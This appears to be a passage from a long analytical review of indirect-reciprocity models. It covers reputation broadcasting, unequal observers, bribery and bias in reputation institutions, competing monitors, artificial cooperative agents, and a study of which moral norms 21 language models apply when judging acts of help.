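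When half the population is well informed, defectors no longer gain. The well-informed recognise one another and earn a point more than the rest. A one-act observer in this population earns 1.92 points by discriminating. She would earn 2.67 if she helped everybody, because nearly all the well-informed would approve of her, and 2.93 if she copied a well-informed neighbour's list.

(These are averages for a very large population in which different people's errors are independent. If everybody saw the same 25 acts, or misread them in the same way, the figures would differ.)

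Observers may also differ in accuracy. In *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, Le and Baek (2025) modelled 100 people who judge each other privately, one act at a time, each with a permanent error rate between 0 and 50 per cent. They wanted to know whether error-prone people think differently of others, and whether they suffer for it.

Under Simple Standing, an observer with error rate σ approves of a share of people given by the approximate formula (3 − 2σ)/4. A perfectly careful observer approves of 75 per cent, and one who judges at random approves of 50 per cent. Careless observers are also harsher under L1, L2, L4 and L5. Under Stern Judging, carelessness makes no difference, since every observer ends up approving of half the people. Accuracy about single acts therefore does not have the same effect as 25 observations in the table above, because a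 careful observer still judges by one act, and that act often depended on somebody else's mistaken opinions.

Only L8 reverses the pattern, with careful observers harsher than careless ones. Le and Baek conclude that L8 is the best protected of the leading eight against errors, because it heavily punishes error-prone people. This is an odd use of "protected", since by their formula a perfectly careful follower of L8 approves of nobody, and they acknowledge that L8 produces the least cooperation of the eight. The average error rate of 25 per cent is also far above the 2 per cent that most modellers use.

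### Rare observation under a shared reputation

The effect of limited observation depends on whether reputations are shared. In the first model in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, where they are shared, somebody observes each act only with probability q₀, but q₀ doesn't affect how much people cooperate or whether cooperation is stable.

The reason is that two effects cancel. Helping a good recipient is worthwhile if

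[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] × Δv > c,

where R(G,C) and R(G,D) are the chances of a good reputation after helping and after refusing, and Δv is what a good reputation is worth compared with a bad one. When somebody observes every act, a reputation lasts for one encounter as a recipient, so Δv = b. When observers miss most acts, the left-hand bracket shrinks by the factor q₀, but a reputation now lasts 1/q₀ times as long, so Δv grows to b/q₀. The product does not change.

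With b = 5 and one act in ten observed, a donor's help has a 10 per cent chance of counting. If it counts, she keeps the good reputation for ten encounters on average and receives 50 points instead of 5. Her expected return is therefore 5 points, the same as if somebody observed everything she did. The paper extends the proof to norms that also use the donor's earlier reputation. Under these norms too, missing some acts only slows the process, and the share of people in good standing settles at the same level.

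The argument holds only if reputations persist when nobody is looking, everyone shares them, and people stay long enough for a rare observation to matter. The paper states the last condition without putting a number on it, but a small extension gives one. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of leaving for good after every round, with b = 5, c = 1 and no errors, helping is worthwhile as long as observers see at least about one act in 400. That is very sparse observation, since people stay for only 100 rounds on average.

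Having few observers for each act is harmless when people share a reputation, but it makes cooperation unstable when they assess each other privately. The fewer people watch each act, the closer their private opinions come to being independent, and Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is stable when opinions are independent.

A broadcast not only improves weak observers' information but also makes their own lack of observations irrelevant. Dana's neighbour may never have seen her do anything, but he can use the list to decide how to treat her, and everyone else will use the same list to judge what he does. In the opening illustration, the one-act observer is wrong about Dana 20 per cent of the time. If he follows the 25-act observer's list instead, his error rate falls to about 0.04 per cent and the two never disagree. In the population where half see 25 acts, a list that everybody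 followed would raise one-act observers from 1.92 to 3.92 points and 25-act observers from 2.93 to 3.92, so the 25-act observers would also gain from publishing.

This requires weak observers to receive the broadcast. The same paper analyses a second kind of gap, called reputation fading, in which the recipient's reputation is available only with probability q_f. Donors must then help people of unknown standing, and cooperation is stable only if q_f × b > c. At b/c = 5, people must know the recipient's reputation in more than one encounter in five, which is far more demanding than one act in 400. An institution with a limited budget would therefore do better to ensure that everyone can look up reputations than to watch everything people do. Costly punishment of bad recipients can relax the condition. If people can give up 0.5 points to take 4 points from a bad recipient, one encounter in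 nine is enough. The formula is also optimistic about a patchy broadcast, because it assumes that the donor and the onlookers always miss the reputation together. If some of them had it and others did not, they could disagree again.

Extra observation does little to make cooperation more stable under a shared list. With assessment errors, failed help and misread refusals all at 2 per cent, by the paper's formula, cooperation is stable under Stern Judging and Simple Standing only if b/c exceeds 1.08. An assessor who never misjudged or misread anything would lower this only to 1.02. A careful assessor does much more for people whom the list wrongly shows as bad than for the stability of cooperation.

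### Artificial agents where reputations are public

A well-informed machine could also take part in the exchange of help. Pires and Santos modelled this twice, first with public and then with private reputations. The artificial agents broadcast nothing, so neither model includes an institution. The "humans" in both studies are simulated players.

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, put artificial agents with a fixed strategy into a population of 100. In the main version the agents are discriminators, and everybody judges them by the same norm they use for people. One observer's verdict becomes everyone's opinion. With b/c = 2 and error rates of 1 per cent, the population without agents defects most of the time under every norm.

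With four discriminating agents among the 100 players, selection instead favours discriminators under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, and both discriminators and unconditional cooperators under Scoring. Cooperation is nearly complete under Simple Standing and Stern Judging once agents make up around 5 per cent of the population, or about 15 per cent at b/c = 1.1. (The paper prints these shares as 0.05% and 0.15%, which can't be right for a population of 100.) Under Scoring, cooperation peaks at a small share of agents and then falls slightly as the share grows, while under Shunning it hardly changes.

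Under Stern Judging without errors, discriminators earn more than defectors only when they make up more than c/b of the population, or half of it at b/c = 2. A few agents can still have a large effect, partly because people can copy them while the agents never copy anybody, so they keep supplying new discriminators to a population that would otherwise lose them. When Pires and Santos stopped people from copying agents, the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern, so part of it comes from the help that agents give and withhold.

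Other kinds of agent did worse:

- Agents that always defect destroyed whatever cooperation there was, even when help was very valuable and the agents were few.
- Agents that always help left cooperation among the people largely unchanged, because defectors exploited them.
- Discriminating agents that everybody always regards as good raised cooperation under all four norms, including Shunning.
- Discriminating agents that everybody always regards as bad helped in small numbers, but larger numbers reduced cooperation, since such agents often refuse one another.

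Pires and Santos warn that the success of agents that people always regard as good does not justify trusting machines blindly. These agents deserve their reputation by construction, because they never stop discriminating and nobody can corrupt them.

### Artificial agents where reputations are private

The 2025 model is closer to the case of unequal observers, because people in it judge privately and disagree. Pires and Santos add one artificial agent, or many that share every assessment, and let τ be the probability that a person's next encounter is with the agent instead of another person. The agent is again a fixed discriminator. Nobody can copy it, and people judge it only by whether it helps, as under Scoring, whatever norm they apply to each other. The population again has 100 members, and the error rates are again 1 per cent.

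Without the agent, cooperation is close to zero except under Scoring, where it stays below 65 per cent. The table lists these results alongside those for public reputations.

| Norm | Public reputations, b/c = 2, more agents | Private reputations, more encounters with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | rises quickly, then slips slightly | rises from a modest level, even at low τ |
| Simple Standing | nearly complete at about 5% agents | very high at low τ |
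| Stern Judging | nearly complete at about 5% agents | jumps to nearly complete, but only at higher τ |
| Shunning | little change | jumps to nearly complete, but only at higher τ |

Pires and Santos attribute the agent's success partly to its ability to assess people through direct interactions on a larger scale than anyone else. In their equations, however, the agent judges a person by one act at a time, like everybody else, so it has no larger M. Its advantage is that a share τ of the acts it judges are towards the agent itself, and it always counts itself as good. A refusal to help it is therefore unjustified, with no third party's standing to disagree about. This lets the agent tell defectors from cooperators even where people's opinions of each other are noise.

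It then rewards people according to that knowledge. Suppose nobody else discriminates and the agent is always right about who cooperates. An unconditional cooperator receives b from the agent in a share τ of her encounters, and a defector receives nothing from it. Helping everyone costs c, so cooperators do better than defectors only if τ > c/b. At b/c = 3, the agent must therefore take part in more than one encounter in three, and in a larger share if it makes mistakes. This threshold largely explains the sudden jumps under Stern Judging and Shunning, where people's own opinions barely separate cooperators from defectors until the agent's help makes cooperation worthwhile. Under Simple Standing, people can partly tell cooperators from defectors once most people cooperate, so much less help from the agent is enough.

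After the jump, most people help unconditionally and a minority discriminate, so the agent partly replaces indirect reciprocity instead of repairing it. The model also leaves out who bears the agent's costs. Helping in a third of all encounters is a large subsidy, and a real operator would have to pay for it.

Agreement between people did not always rise with cooperation. Encounters with the agent reduced disagreement under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but increased it under Shunning, where people had agreed that nearly everybody was bad. Disagreement hardly changed under Scoring.

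Pires and Santos also let people judge the agent by the same norm they use for each other. Simple Standing then produced more cooperation, and Stern Judging reached its jump in cooperation at a lower b/c, though disagreement under Stern Judging stayed at its maximum. Shunning did worse. Cooperation therefore improved under two of the three norms that changed, which is at odds with their suggestion that judging machines simply, by their actions, may do more for cooperation than complex judgment. Their other summary, that the agent does more good when people judge it leniently, fits the results better.

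Pires and Santos chose the agent's norm themselves. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* instead tests which norm a language model applies when left to judge.

### The missing model of unequal observers and an institution

No published model appears to combine observers of unequal capacity with an institution that broadcasts reputations, though several come close. Michel-Mata and colleagues let M differ between people, and Le and Baek let error rates differ, but neither model includes an institution. In the gossip model of Wu and Silva, an unlimited broadcast radius approximates a central rating system, but every agent sees equally far. Mun and colleagues average private opinions with equal weight to form a public reputation, so a person who saw one act has as much influence as a person who saw 25. Radzvilavicius and colleagues come closest, because their institution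 with Q members uses Q acts while a private assessor uses one. They vary Q, but not what the private assessors can see.

The omission matters because what people can see for themselves affects how strong their incentive is to follow an institution. The earlier analysis of adherence found that someone who stops following the list loses heavily, but it assumed that this person judged others by one act. Suppose a single public judge applies Stern Judging, all error rates are 2 per cent, b = 5 and c = 1. Combining the two sets of equations gives these results for one person who ignores the list.

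| The person | Earns |
|---|---|
| Follows the list | 3.77 |
| Ignores it and judges by one act | 1.92 |
| Ignores it, looks twice and forgives once | 3.53 |

A dissenter who sees two acts and forgives one ends up with nearly the same opinions as the judge, because both consider nearly everyone good. She loses 0.24 points, while a dissenter who sees one act loses 1.85. People who can check for themselves could therefore leave a bad institution and lose little. Those who see only one act would depend on a poor judge almost as much as on a good one, and would be the least able to tell which they had. If a machine took over most of the observing and people got out of the habit, more of them would be in that position.

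## Models of bribery, bias and competing monitors

The judges in the earlier models make mistakes, but they are honest and unpaid. Members of real institutions need an income, and some would sell a good verdict or treat a group unfairly. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Taylor Kessinger and Joshua Plotkin work out how a population could fund an institution and stop its members from selling reputations.

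### What people would pay for a judge

With a single judge and Stern Judging, discriminators earn (b − c)(1 − u), or 3.92 points per round at b = 5, c = 1 and u = 0.02. Without the judge, people judge privately, defectors take over and everyone earns nothing. Kessinger and Plotkin therefore take 3.92 points as the largest tax that people would rationally pay. A tax here is any compulsory contribution, not necessarily money. The actual tax is a share r of that maximum. In a town of 1,000 with r = 0.1, each resident pays 0.39 points and a single judge earns 392 per round.

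Paying is rational for the town as a whole but not for each resident, because people who haven't paid hear the broadcast too. The institution therefore audits people. In each round it catches an evader with probability δ and lists her as bad. The others then refuse to help her, which costs them nothing. Kessinger and Plotkin show that discriminators gain nothing by evading the tax if δ exceeds r, so at r = 0.1 the audits must catch more than one evader in ten. (This is slightly stricter than necessary. An evader whom the audit catches goes on helping others while nobody helps her, and once we count that cost, 8 per cent is enough at b = 5.)

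Defectors who evade the tax are less of a threat, because they nearly always have a bad reputation already. A lone defector earns 0.20 points even if nobody audits her, so discriminators who pay the tax earn more than she does until it takes 95 per cent of the maximum. Nothing else in the model limits r. An institution that set its own tax and caught most evaders could keep most of what cooperation produces and still leave people slightly better off than they would be without it.

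### The price of a good reputation

If a member takes a bribe, an audit exposes her with probability β and she loses that round's salary, s. She therefore accepts any bribe larger than βs.

Consider a defector who pays no tax and bribes the judge every round. She always has a good reputation, so she earns b minus the bribe. The taxpayers earn more than she does if

(b − c)(1 − u)[1 + (Nβ − 1)r] > b,

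where N is the size of the population. No ratio of benefit to cost is high enough to satisfy this unless Nβ exceeds 1 + u/(r(1 − u)), which is about 1.2 at u = 0.02 and r = 0.1. Slightly above that value, cooperation is stable only if help is extremely valuable. At Nβ = 2, b/c must exceed about 13.8. At Nβ = 5 it must exceed 3.7, and at Nβ = 10 about 2.2.

The Nβ condition compares payoffs within one round, and N enters it only through the judge's salary. A thousand people pay that salary, and a single briber has to compensate the judge for the risk of losing it. This explanation is simpler than that of Kessinger and Plotkin, who interpret Nβ as a race between audits and the spread of bribery by imitation.

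For the same reason, an underfunded institution is cheap to capture. The table shows the formula's results for a town of 1,000 where an auditor checks the judge on average once every 200 rounds (Nβ = 5), with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Tax share r | Judge's salary | Smallest bribe | Briber earns | Taxpayer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39 | 0.20 | 4.80 | 3.88 |
| 5% | 196 | 0.98 | 4.02 | 3.72 |
| 10% | 392 | 1.96 | 3.04 | 3.53 |
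| 20% | 784 | 3.92 | 1.08 | 3.14 |

Bribery is profitable whenever the tax share is below about 7 per cent. Raising the tax makes both honest people and bribers poorer, but bribers lose more.

The calculation covers only one briber at a time, which probably makes bribery look harder than it is. The judge risks the same salary whether she takes one bribe or several, at least if extra bribes don't make an audit more likely to expose her. At Nβ = 10 and r = 0.1, a lone briber must pay 3.92 points and ends up with 1.08, less than a taxpayer's 3.53. Three bribers who split the sum pay 1.31 each and end up with 3.69, more than a taxpayer. Kessinger and Plotkin mention that wealthy or well-connected groups might coordinate this way, but their stability conditions don't cover it.

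The assumption that only the current round's salary counts works in the opposite direction. They write that a longer view would not affect the argument, but that is true only if a corrupt judge loses a single round's pay. If she loses the post for good, and would otherwise have expected ten rounds' pay, the smallest bribe is ten times as large. Secure and well-paid posts therefore protect an institution better than the formula suggests.

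Some defectors may bribe the judge only after an audit has caught them evading tax. Better audits then give them more chances to buy a good reputation. This danger is minor with the values used here. Even if bribes were free, such defectors would earn more than taxpayers only if audits caught more than 69 per cent of evaders.

Divisions in a society also lower the price of a bribe. In the earlier example of five groups that mix freely, people already cooperate to some extent without a central judge, so the largest tax they would rationally pay falls from 3.92 points to 1.54. At the same r, the judge's salary also falls, so at b/c = 5 and r = 0.1, Nβ must exceed 8.0 to deter a lone briber, compared with 3.8 in an undivided population. If one of the five groups stops paying, the salary and the smallest bribe fall by another fifth. Kessinger and Plotkin warn of a "death spiral", in which members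 of the remaining groups find it easier to bribe their way to a good reputation.

The results on tax and evasion also apply to an AI-run institution, because somebody has to pay for the system and everyone would prefer that somebody else did. The bribery results depend on a judge with a salary to lose, and Kessinger and Plotkin say that members may be open to bribes "insofar as they are human". An AI system draws no salary, so the bribe formula doesn't apply to it. Setting s to zero would give a bribe of zero, which wrongly implies that anyone could buy the system for nothing.

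The company or agency running the system does have revenue to lose, so the formula might apply to it. Auditors would then have to examine the operator, who could change every verdict at once. People could also try to deceive the system without paying anyone. The model has no term for this, but a trick that works repeatedly and can be copied would resemble a bribe whose cost many people share.

### A list that is wrong about the same people

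An institution can also make good people look bad, which is the opposite of what bribery does. The damage depends on whether it keeps mislabelling the same people. In an illustrative example that is not a published result, an institution wrongly lists 10 per cent of a large population as bad, everybody follows the list, and nobody makes any other error. As before, b = 5 and c = 1.

| What the institution does | The other 90% earn | The listed 10% earn | Average |
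|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lists a different 10% at random each round | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Always lists the same 10%, who go on helping | 4.1 | −0.9 | 3.6 |
| Always lists the same 10%, who stop helping | 3.6 | 0 | 3.24 |

(In the second row, everyone takes a turn on the list, so both columns give the long-run average.)

Random errors and systematic bias at first reduce the population's earnings by the same amount. But random errors reduce everyone's earnings by 0.4 points, while systematic bias raises the majority's by 0.1, because the excluded still help the majority, which no longer helps them. A majority that looked only at its own earnings would have no reason to object to the bias.

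The excluded have no reason to go on helping, since nothing they do improves their reputation. Once they stop, the majority earns 3.6 points, less than under an unbiased list. The list also now appears correct to an auditor who compares it with people's conduct, because everyone listed as bad refuses to help and everyone listed as good helps. Unlike bribery, bias involves no payment to look for, so the auditor would need older records to discover that the listing came before the refusals.

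Under Stern Judging, the rule that sustains cooperation also enforces the bias. Suppose a member of the majority also helps the excluded. One in ten of her encounters is with an excluded person, and the judge marks her as bad for helping if that encounter is picked. After the excluded have stopped helping, she earns 3.05 points and her neighbours earn 3.6. The help accounts for 0.1 of the difference, and the rest comes from her lost reputation. Under Simple Standing, she would keep her reputation and earn 3.5. A lenient norm therefore greatly reduces what people lose by ignoring an unfair list, though many must do so before the excluded notice a difference.

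*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* examines one likely source of such bias, judging people by the reputation of their social group instead of by their own record. Group reputations are easier to track, but relying on them weakens the link between a person's conduct and the help they receive.

Bias can even do some of the work of an institution. Kessinger and Plotkin analyse private assessors who follow Stern Judging but all agree that the members of one out-group are bad. Donors can then earn approval from everyone by refusing to help the out-group, and this partly restores the agreement that private assessment destroys. At u = 0.02, their formula makes cooperation among the remaining people stable if b/c exceeds 2.8 when the out-group is half of the population, and 11 when it is a tenth. Without an out-group, no ratio is high enough. (A slander that everyone repeats had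 a similar effect in the gossip models.)

Even the favoured half earns only about 1.75 points under this arrangement at b = 5 and c = 1, compared with 3.92 under an unbiased judge. Once there is a central institution, discriminators have good reputations with probability 1 − u whether or not it shares the bias, so they no longer need a scapegoat to agree with one another. But nothing in the model pushes the institution to drop the bias. This fits Kessinger and Plotkin's historical example of the medieval Church, which broadcast moral rulings that protected non-combatants in war but did not extend this protection to non-believers.

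### Adding members

Adding members to an institution does not necessarily protect it against both bribery and bias, because the voting rule that best prevents one is the worst at preventing the other. The table for a three-member institution follows directly from the voting rule.

| Approvals needed for a good reputation | Members a defector must bribe | Members who can exclude someone |
|---|---|---|
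| Three of three | 3 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| One of three | 1 | 3 |

The strict rule did best under Stern Judging in simulations by Radzvilavicius and colleagues, but it allows a single prejudiced member to ruin anyone's reputation. Under the tolerant rule, one corrupt member is enough to sell someone a good reputation.

Kessinger and Plotkin find that the size of the institution doesn't affect the total cost of bribery, because a larger institution divides the same tax revenue into smaller salaries. But they assume that a briber pays every member. Under the tolerant rule she needs to bribe only one, so with three members she would pay a third of that total.

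A majority rule is a reasonable compromise, as long as the members' prejudices differ. Three copies of one AI system would share theirs.

### Voting for monitors

People could also choose between competing judges. Nakamura and Dieckmann (2016), in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled two monitors who sell reputation information. Observing people costs money, so a dishonest monitor saves money by not looking and makes up plausible records. If 90 per cent of people are in good standing, for instance, it lists a person it didn't watch as good with probability 90 per cent.

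Only discriminators buy the information, and only they vote. Occasionally one monitor slightly changes its fee or the share of encounters it observes. The clients of the two monitors then compare their earnings and vote for the monitor they prefer, and the less popular monitor copies the other. Voting happens much faster than people change their strategies in the donation game.

In Nakamura and Dieckmann's model, competition between monitors could make monitoring grow from nothing and sustain cooperation under two of the three norms tested, Stern Judging and Simple Standing (which they call Stern and Mild). This required enough discriminators at the start and clients who responded strongly to differences between the monitors. Under the third norm, Scoring, better monitoring exposed discriminators who had refused to help defectors, which harmed the monitors' own customers. Demand for monitoring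 collapsed, and defectors took over.

When the monitors used different norms, the stern one always beat the mild one, because the mild monitor's clients help the stern monitor's clients more often than they are helped by them. But a population served by stern monitors cooperates less than one served by mild monitors, and needs far more surveillance. When watching becomes expensive, mild monitors can watch less with only a small loss of cooperation. Stern monitors have to keep watching closely even then, because any disagreement between the two monitors spreads from recipients to donors, as it did between Ana and Ben. Clients thus choose the monitor that gives them an advantage over the other monitor's clients, even though everyone would cooperate more if both monitors were mild.

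A monitor that uses Scoring can displace the stern monitor when defectors are common, and a mild monitor can displace the one that uses Scoring. This creates a cycle like rock, paper, scissors.

Voting is even less effective against bias. In the exclusion example, the majority earns 4.1 points under the biased list and 4.0 under an accurate one, so at first it would vote for the biased list. After the excluded stop helping, everyone would gain if all clients switched to the accurate monitor, but the first client to switch would start helping the excluded and earn 3.05 points instead of 3.6. Voters who compare the current earnings of the two monitors' clients would still prefer the biased monitor. To remove it, they would have to compare a society where everyone uses the biased monitor with one where everyone uses the accurate monitor, and switch together.

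### Monitors with reputations to lose

Monitors may also stay honest because they want people to trust them. *The social leverage effect* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of villages in rural Japan that hired detectives to protect communal forests. A villager could easily cut too much wood unnoticed, but a detective who took bribes or imposed unfair fines was much more likely to attract attention, and had a hard-earned reputation to lose.

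In their model, a person sometimes receives someone's trust and can repay it or cheat. At other times, the person can contribute to an institution or free-ride. Repaying and contributing both reduce a person's immediate payoff and bring only a better reputation, which makes later partners more willing to trust that person. For each unit of contributions, the institution produces ρ units of incentives, which it can use for rewards, fines or closer monitoring of those who receive trust.

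Whether people repay trust depends on their patience, which is how much they value the next round's payoffs as a fraction of today's. Lie-Panis and colleagues define the difficulty of cooperation as the least patience at which repaying is worthwhile when partners distrust people they know nothing about. If the difficulty is 1 or more, nobody repays. In their main calculations, contributing reduces a person's payoff by a third as much as repaying does, and others are three times as likely to see it, so it initially requires only a ninth of the patience.

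The effect can be large. Suppose the difficulty is 1.5, nearly everyone contributes, and the institution spends half of its incentives on fines and half on monitoring. With ρ = 3, the paper's formulas imply that the required value falls from 1.5 to about 0.3, so even fairly impatient people reciprocate trust. With ρ = 1/3, it falls only to about 1.2, and nobody reciprocates. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this social leverage, because a weak concern for reputation is enough to support the institution, which then supports cooperation that this concern could not have supported alone.

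The model offers a plausible account of what keeps the judges honest, but it has to assume that contributing remains easier to observe than repaying trust and takes less sacrifice. Lie-Panis and colleagues don't model people who subvert the institution for private gain, which they leave to later work, so the model covers detectives who shirk better than detectives who take bribes. It also predicts that institutions work best where people are already patient and cooperative, so they are likely to be weakest where they are most needed. The paper cites a comparison of 23 societies in which institutions were better where people were more honest, though good institutions may also make people honest.

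A good reputation also depends on whose opinion counts, since a detective who fined only outsiders might be popular in the village. If an AI ran the institution, the reputation at stake would be the operator's. Observers could in principle check the system's recorded verdicts more easily than a human judge's reasons, but only if the operator let them see the records.

### Rival institutions

If one institution is corrupt or biased, people could turn to another. Models of divided populations show the drawbacks of doing so. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) gives each group its own observer, whose verdicts the whole group shares. The observers all use the same norm, treat insiders and outsiders alike, and make mistakes independently. Each group can therefore represent the clients of one institution.

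Under Stern Judging, people still favour their own group and, as in the five-group example, help outsiders only half the time. Nobody is prejudiced, but outsiders have acted on a different list, so half of their actions look wrong. The table shows the loss when clients of different institutions mix freely, using Kessinger and Plotkin's version of the equations with b = 5, c = 1 and u = 0.02.

| Equal-sized institutions | Encounters with help | Discriminators earn | A lone defector earns | Stable if b/c exceeds |
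|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 3.92 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 74% | 2.96 | 1.35 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 66% | 2.64 | 1.73 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.38 | 2.04 | 3.17 |
| 8 | 56% | 2.24 | 2.21 | 4.76 |
| 10 | 55% | 2.19 | 2.27 | 5.82 |

A single competitor costs the population about a quarter of its earnings, even though both institutions are honest and 98 per cent accurate. With b/c = 5, cooperation survives up to eight institutions. (One formula in Nakamura and Masuda's text would give 76 per cent for two institutions. Their own definition of cooperation gives 74.)

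Disagreement reduces cooperation much less under Simple Standing. With two institutions and free mixing, people still help in about 96 per cent of encounters. But unconditional cooperators can invade if b/c is above 2, and at b/c = 5 discriminators can resist them only if people meet members of their own group more than 80 per cent of the time.

In these calculations people cannot change institutions. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, let people move to whichever of two groups earns more, and in most cases one group eventually absorbed the other. If both groups use Stern Judging and one has 60 per cent of the population, its members earn 3.15 points and the others earn 2.77, because members of the larger group more often meet people who share their list. This difference leads people to leave the smaller group, which widens the gap further.

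Smaller groups can win if they use a different norm. Kessinger and colleagues show that group 1 can take over from a minority if, when the two groups are equal in size,

(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0,

where g₁₂ is the share of group 1's members whom group 2 regards as good, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The first part compares how well each group cooperates internally. The second compares how the groups treat each other, and it has the larger weight, 6 against 4 at b = 5 and c = 1. An institution therefore gains more from a favourable imbalance with its rival than from an equal improvement in cooperation among its own members.

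This favours Stern Judging, which Kessinger and colleagues found the strongest competitor. Suppose it competes with Simple Standing in two equal groups, with u = 0.02 and no execution errors. In the solution to the model's equations, the Simple Standing group regards 90 per cent of the others as good, and the Stern Judging group only 84 per cent. Members of the Stern Judging group earn 3.78 points and members of the Simple Standing group 3.61. If both groups used Simple Standing, everyone would earn 3.85. The stern monitor won in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model for the same reason.

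Once everyone has joined the stern group, cooperation recovers and they all earn 3.92 points. Only one institution then remains, and because adherence tends to lock in, people have little reason to leave even if it later becomes corrupt. A competitor can discipline an institution only while the population is still divided, which is also when disagreement between the two lists lowers payoffs the most.

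People excluded by a biased institution, by contrast, have no reputation to lose by leaving it. In the exclusion example, the excluded 10 per cent could set up their own list and help each other. If they still met people at random, they would earn only 0.4 points, since nine in ten encounters would be with people who refuse to help them. If they arranged for nine in ten of their encounters to be with each other, they would earn 3.6. A rival institution could therefore help them substantially, but only if they kept largely apart from everyone else.

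## Experiments with language models as judges and as gossiping agents

The institutions in these models apply whatever norm the modeller gives them. A language model in charge of a reputation list would instead apply a norm it acquired in training, which its operator may never have examined. Researchers can recover this norm by describing acts of help and refusal to the model and counting its verdicts.

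### The norms of 21 models

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* applies this method to 21 models released up to early 2025. Each prompt describes two people, such as Wei and Mei, and states that the model already has a good or bad opinion of Mei. Wei then either helps Mei or does not, and the model has to call Wei "good" or "bad". The prompts combine five wordings, 16 names typical of four world regions, and nine contexts, ranging from no context to a request for money to buy food. There are 43,200 prompts in total, or 10,800 for each column of the norm table in the first section.

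When the recipient was good, 19 of the 21 models approved of every donor who helped, and most models rarely approved of a refusal. The exception was Llama 2 7B, a small early model from Meta, which approved of almost everything. The models differed widely when the recipient was bad, as the table shows for 12 of them.

| Model | Approves of refusing a good recipient | Approves of helping a bad recipient | Approves of refusing a bad recipient | Nearest norm |
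|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | Scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Scoring |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% | Scoring, partly Simple Standing |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% | halfway between the two |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% | Simple Standing, partly Scoring |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple Standing, partly Scoring |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 97% | 73% | Simple Standing, partly Scoring |
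| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | none |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern Judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | between Scoring and Shunning |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 61% | 1% | between Scoring and Shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | none |

The researchers observe that within most families, larger and later models move from Scoring towards Simple Standing, and they regard this as an improvement. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash do excuse more justified refusals than earlier models from the same companies, but the first column of figures shows that they also excuse more unjustified ones. Some of the movement therefore comes from a growing reluctance to call anybody bad.

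Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often replied that they had too little information to judge, mostly when the donor had refused to help or the context was vague. The researchers left these replies out, so the percentages for the two models cover only the cases they judged. An institution would need a rule for people who get no verdict from its judge.

### Verdicts that depend on names and wording

Every model ran at a temperature of zero, which makes its answers as repeatable as possible. GPT-4o's 69 per cent therefore reflects a model that approves of refusals in some scenarios and disapproves in others, and would largely give the same answers if asked again.

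The context of the request had the largest effect. When the prompt specified a concrete need and the cost and benefit of helping, the models were on average almost 40 per cent less likely to excuse a refusal to help a bad recipient than when the request was vague. Changing names to suggest a different gender or region shifted the average norm by up to nearly 10 per cent. The models were more likely to approve of a woman who refused a man than of a man who refused a woman.

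The evolutionary model then uses these averages as probabilities, as if each verdict were drawn independently. But an institution that used the same language model every day would tend to repeat its mistakes about the same kinds of people, which does more lasting harm than random error. The researchers partly allow for this by recalculating cooperation with norms taken from subsets of the prompts.

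### Cooperation under these norms

The researchers put the norms into a simulated population of 100 people, with b/c = 5 and error rates of 1 per cent. Everybody consults the same language model and adopts its verdict. When reputations are public, the frequency of cooperation is about 96 per cent under Stern Judging, 75 per cent under Simple Standing, 51 per cent under Scoring and 24 per cent under Shunning. (The methods section prints the same four values for Stern Judging as for Shunning, but the verbal definition is correct.)

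Most of the 21 models have norms that fall between Scoring and Simple Standing and would produce cooperation of 50 to 75 per cent. Only the norm of Llama 3.3 70B would bring cooperation close to the maximum. When people keep separate opinions, the Llama norm produces almost no cooperation, and only norms close to Scoring, such as that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, sustain moderate cooperation.

Solving the study's equations for four of the models shows where the reversal comes from. The second column compares discriminators with a single unconditional cooperator among them, at b = 5 and c = 1. The last two columns give the share of the population that must be discriminators before they earn more than defectors.

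| Model | Discriminators' lead over a cooperator, public | Discriminators needed, public | Discriminators needed, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.09 points | 21% | 87% |
| Grok 2 | 0.00 | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | −0.01 | 26% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.36 | 21% | 24% |

With a public list, Llama 3.3's norm is the only one of the four that gives discriminators a clear advantage over unconditional cooperators, who would otherwise spread and let defectors in. Without the list, discriminators must make up almost the whole population to outearn defectors, so cooperation hardly ever recovers after it collapses. Haiku's norm lets unconditional cooperators spread with or without the list, but discriminators can recover from about a quarter of the population.

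GPT-4o needs the most discriminators under a public list because it approved of one in five refusals to help a good recipient. The researchers find that these approvals are why it produces little cooperation, although its judgments look close to Simple Standing. Grok 2 follows no recognised norm but does well because it never approved of refusing to help a good recipient.

The equations behind the private results treat the verdicts people get from a model as separate draws. This suits people who describe events in their own words or run differently adjusted copies of the model. But two people who asked the same model the same question at a temperature of zero would normally get the same answer, and people who all typed the same facts into one service would disagree less than the private results assume.

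### Choosing a model chooses a norm

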